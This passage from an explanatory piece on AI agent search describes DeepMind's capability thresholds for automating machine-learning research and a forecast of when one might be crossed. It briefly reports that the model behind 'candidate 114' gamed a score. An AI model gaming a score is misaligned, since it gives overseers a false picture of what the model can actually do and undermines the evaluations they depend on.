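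Google DeepMind sets formal thresholds for some of these abilities. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the critical levels for both automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that a crossing would be reported by late 2027.

Neither the thresholds nor the forecast measures gaming. A model can fall well short of both levels and still game a score, as the model behind candidate 114 did, so gaming can be a practical problem for agent search long before recursive self-improvement.
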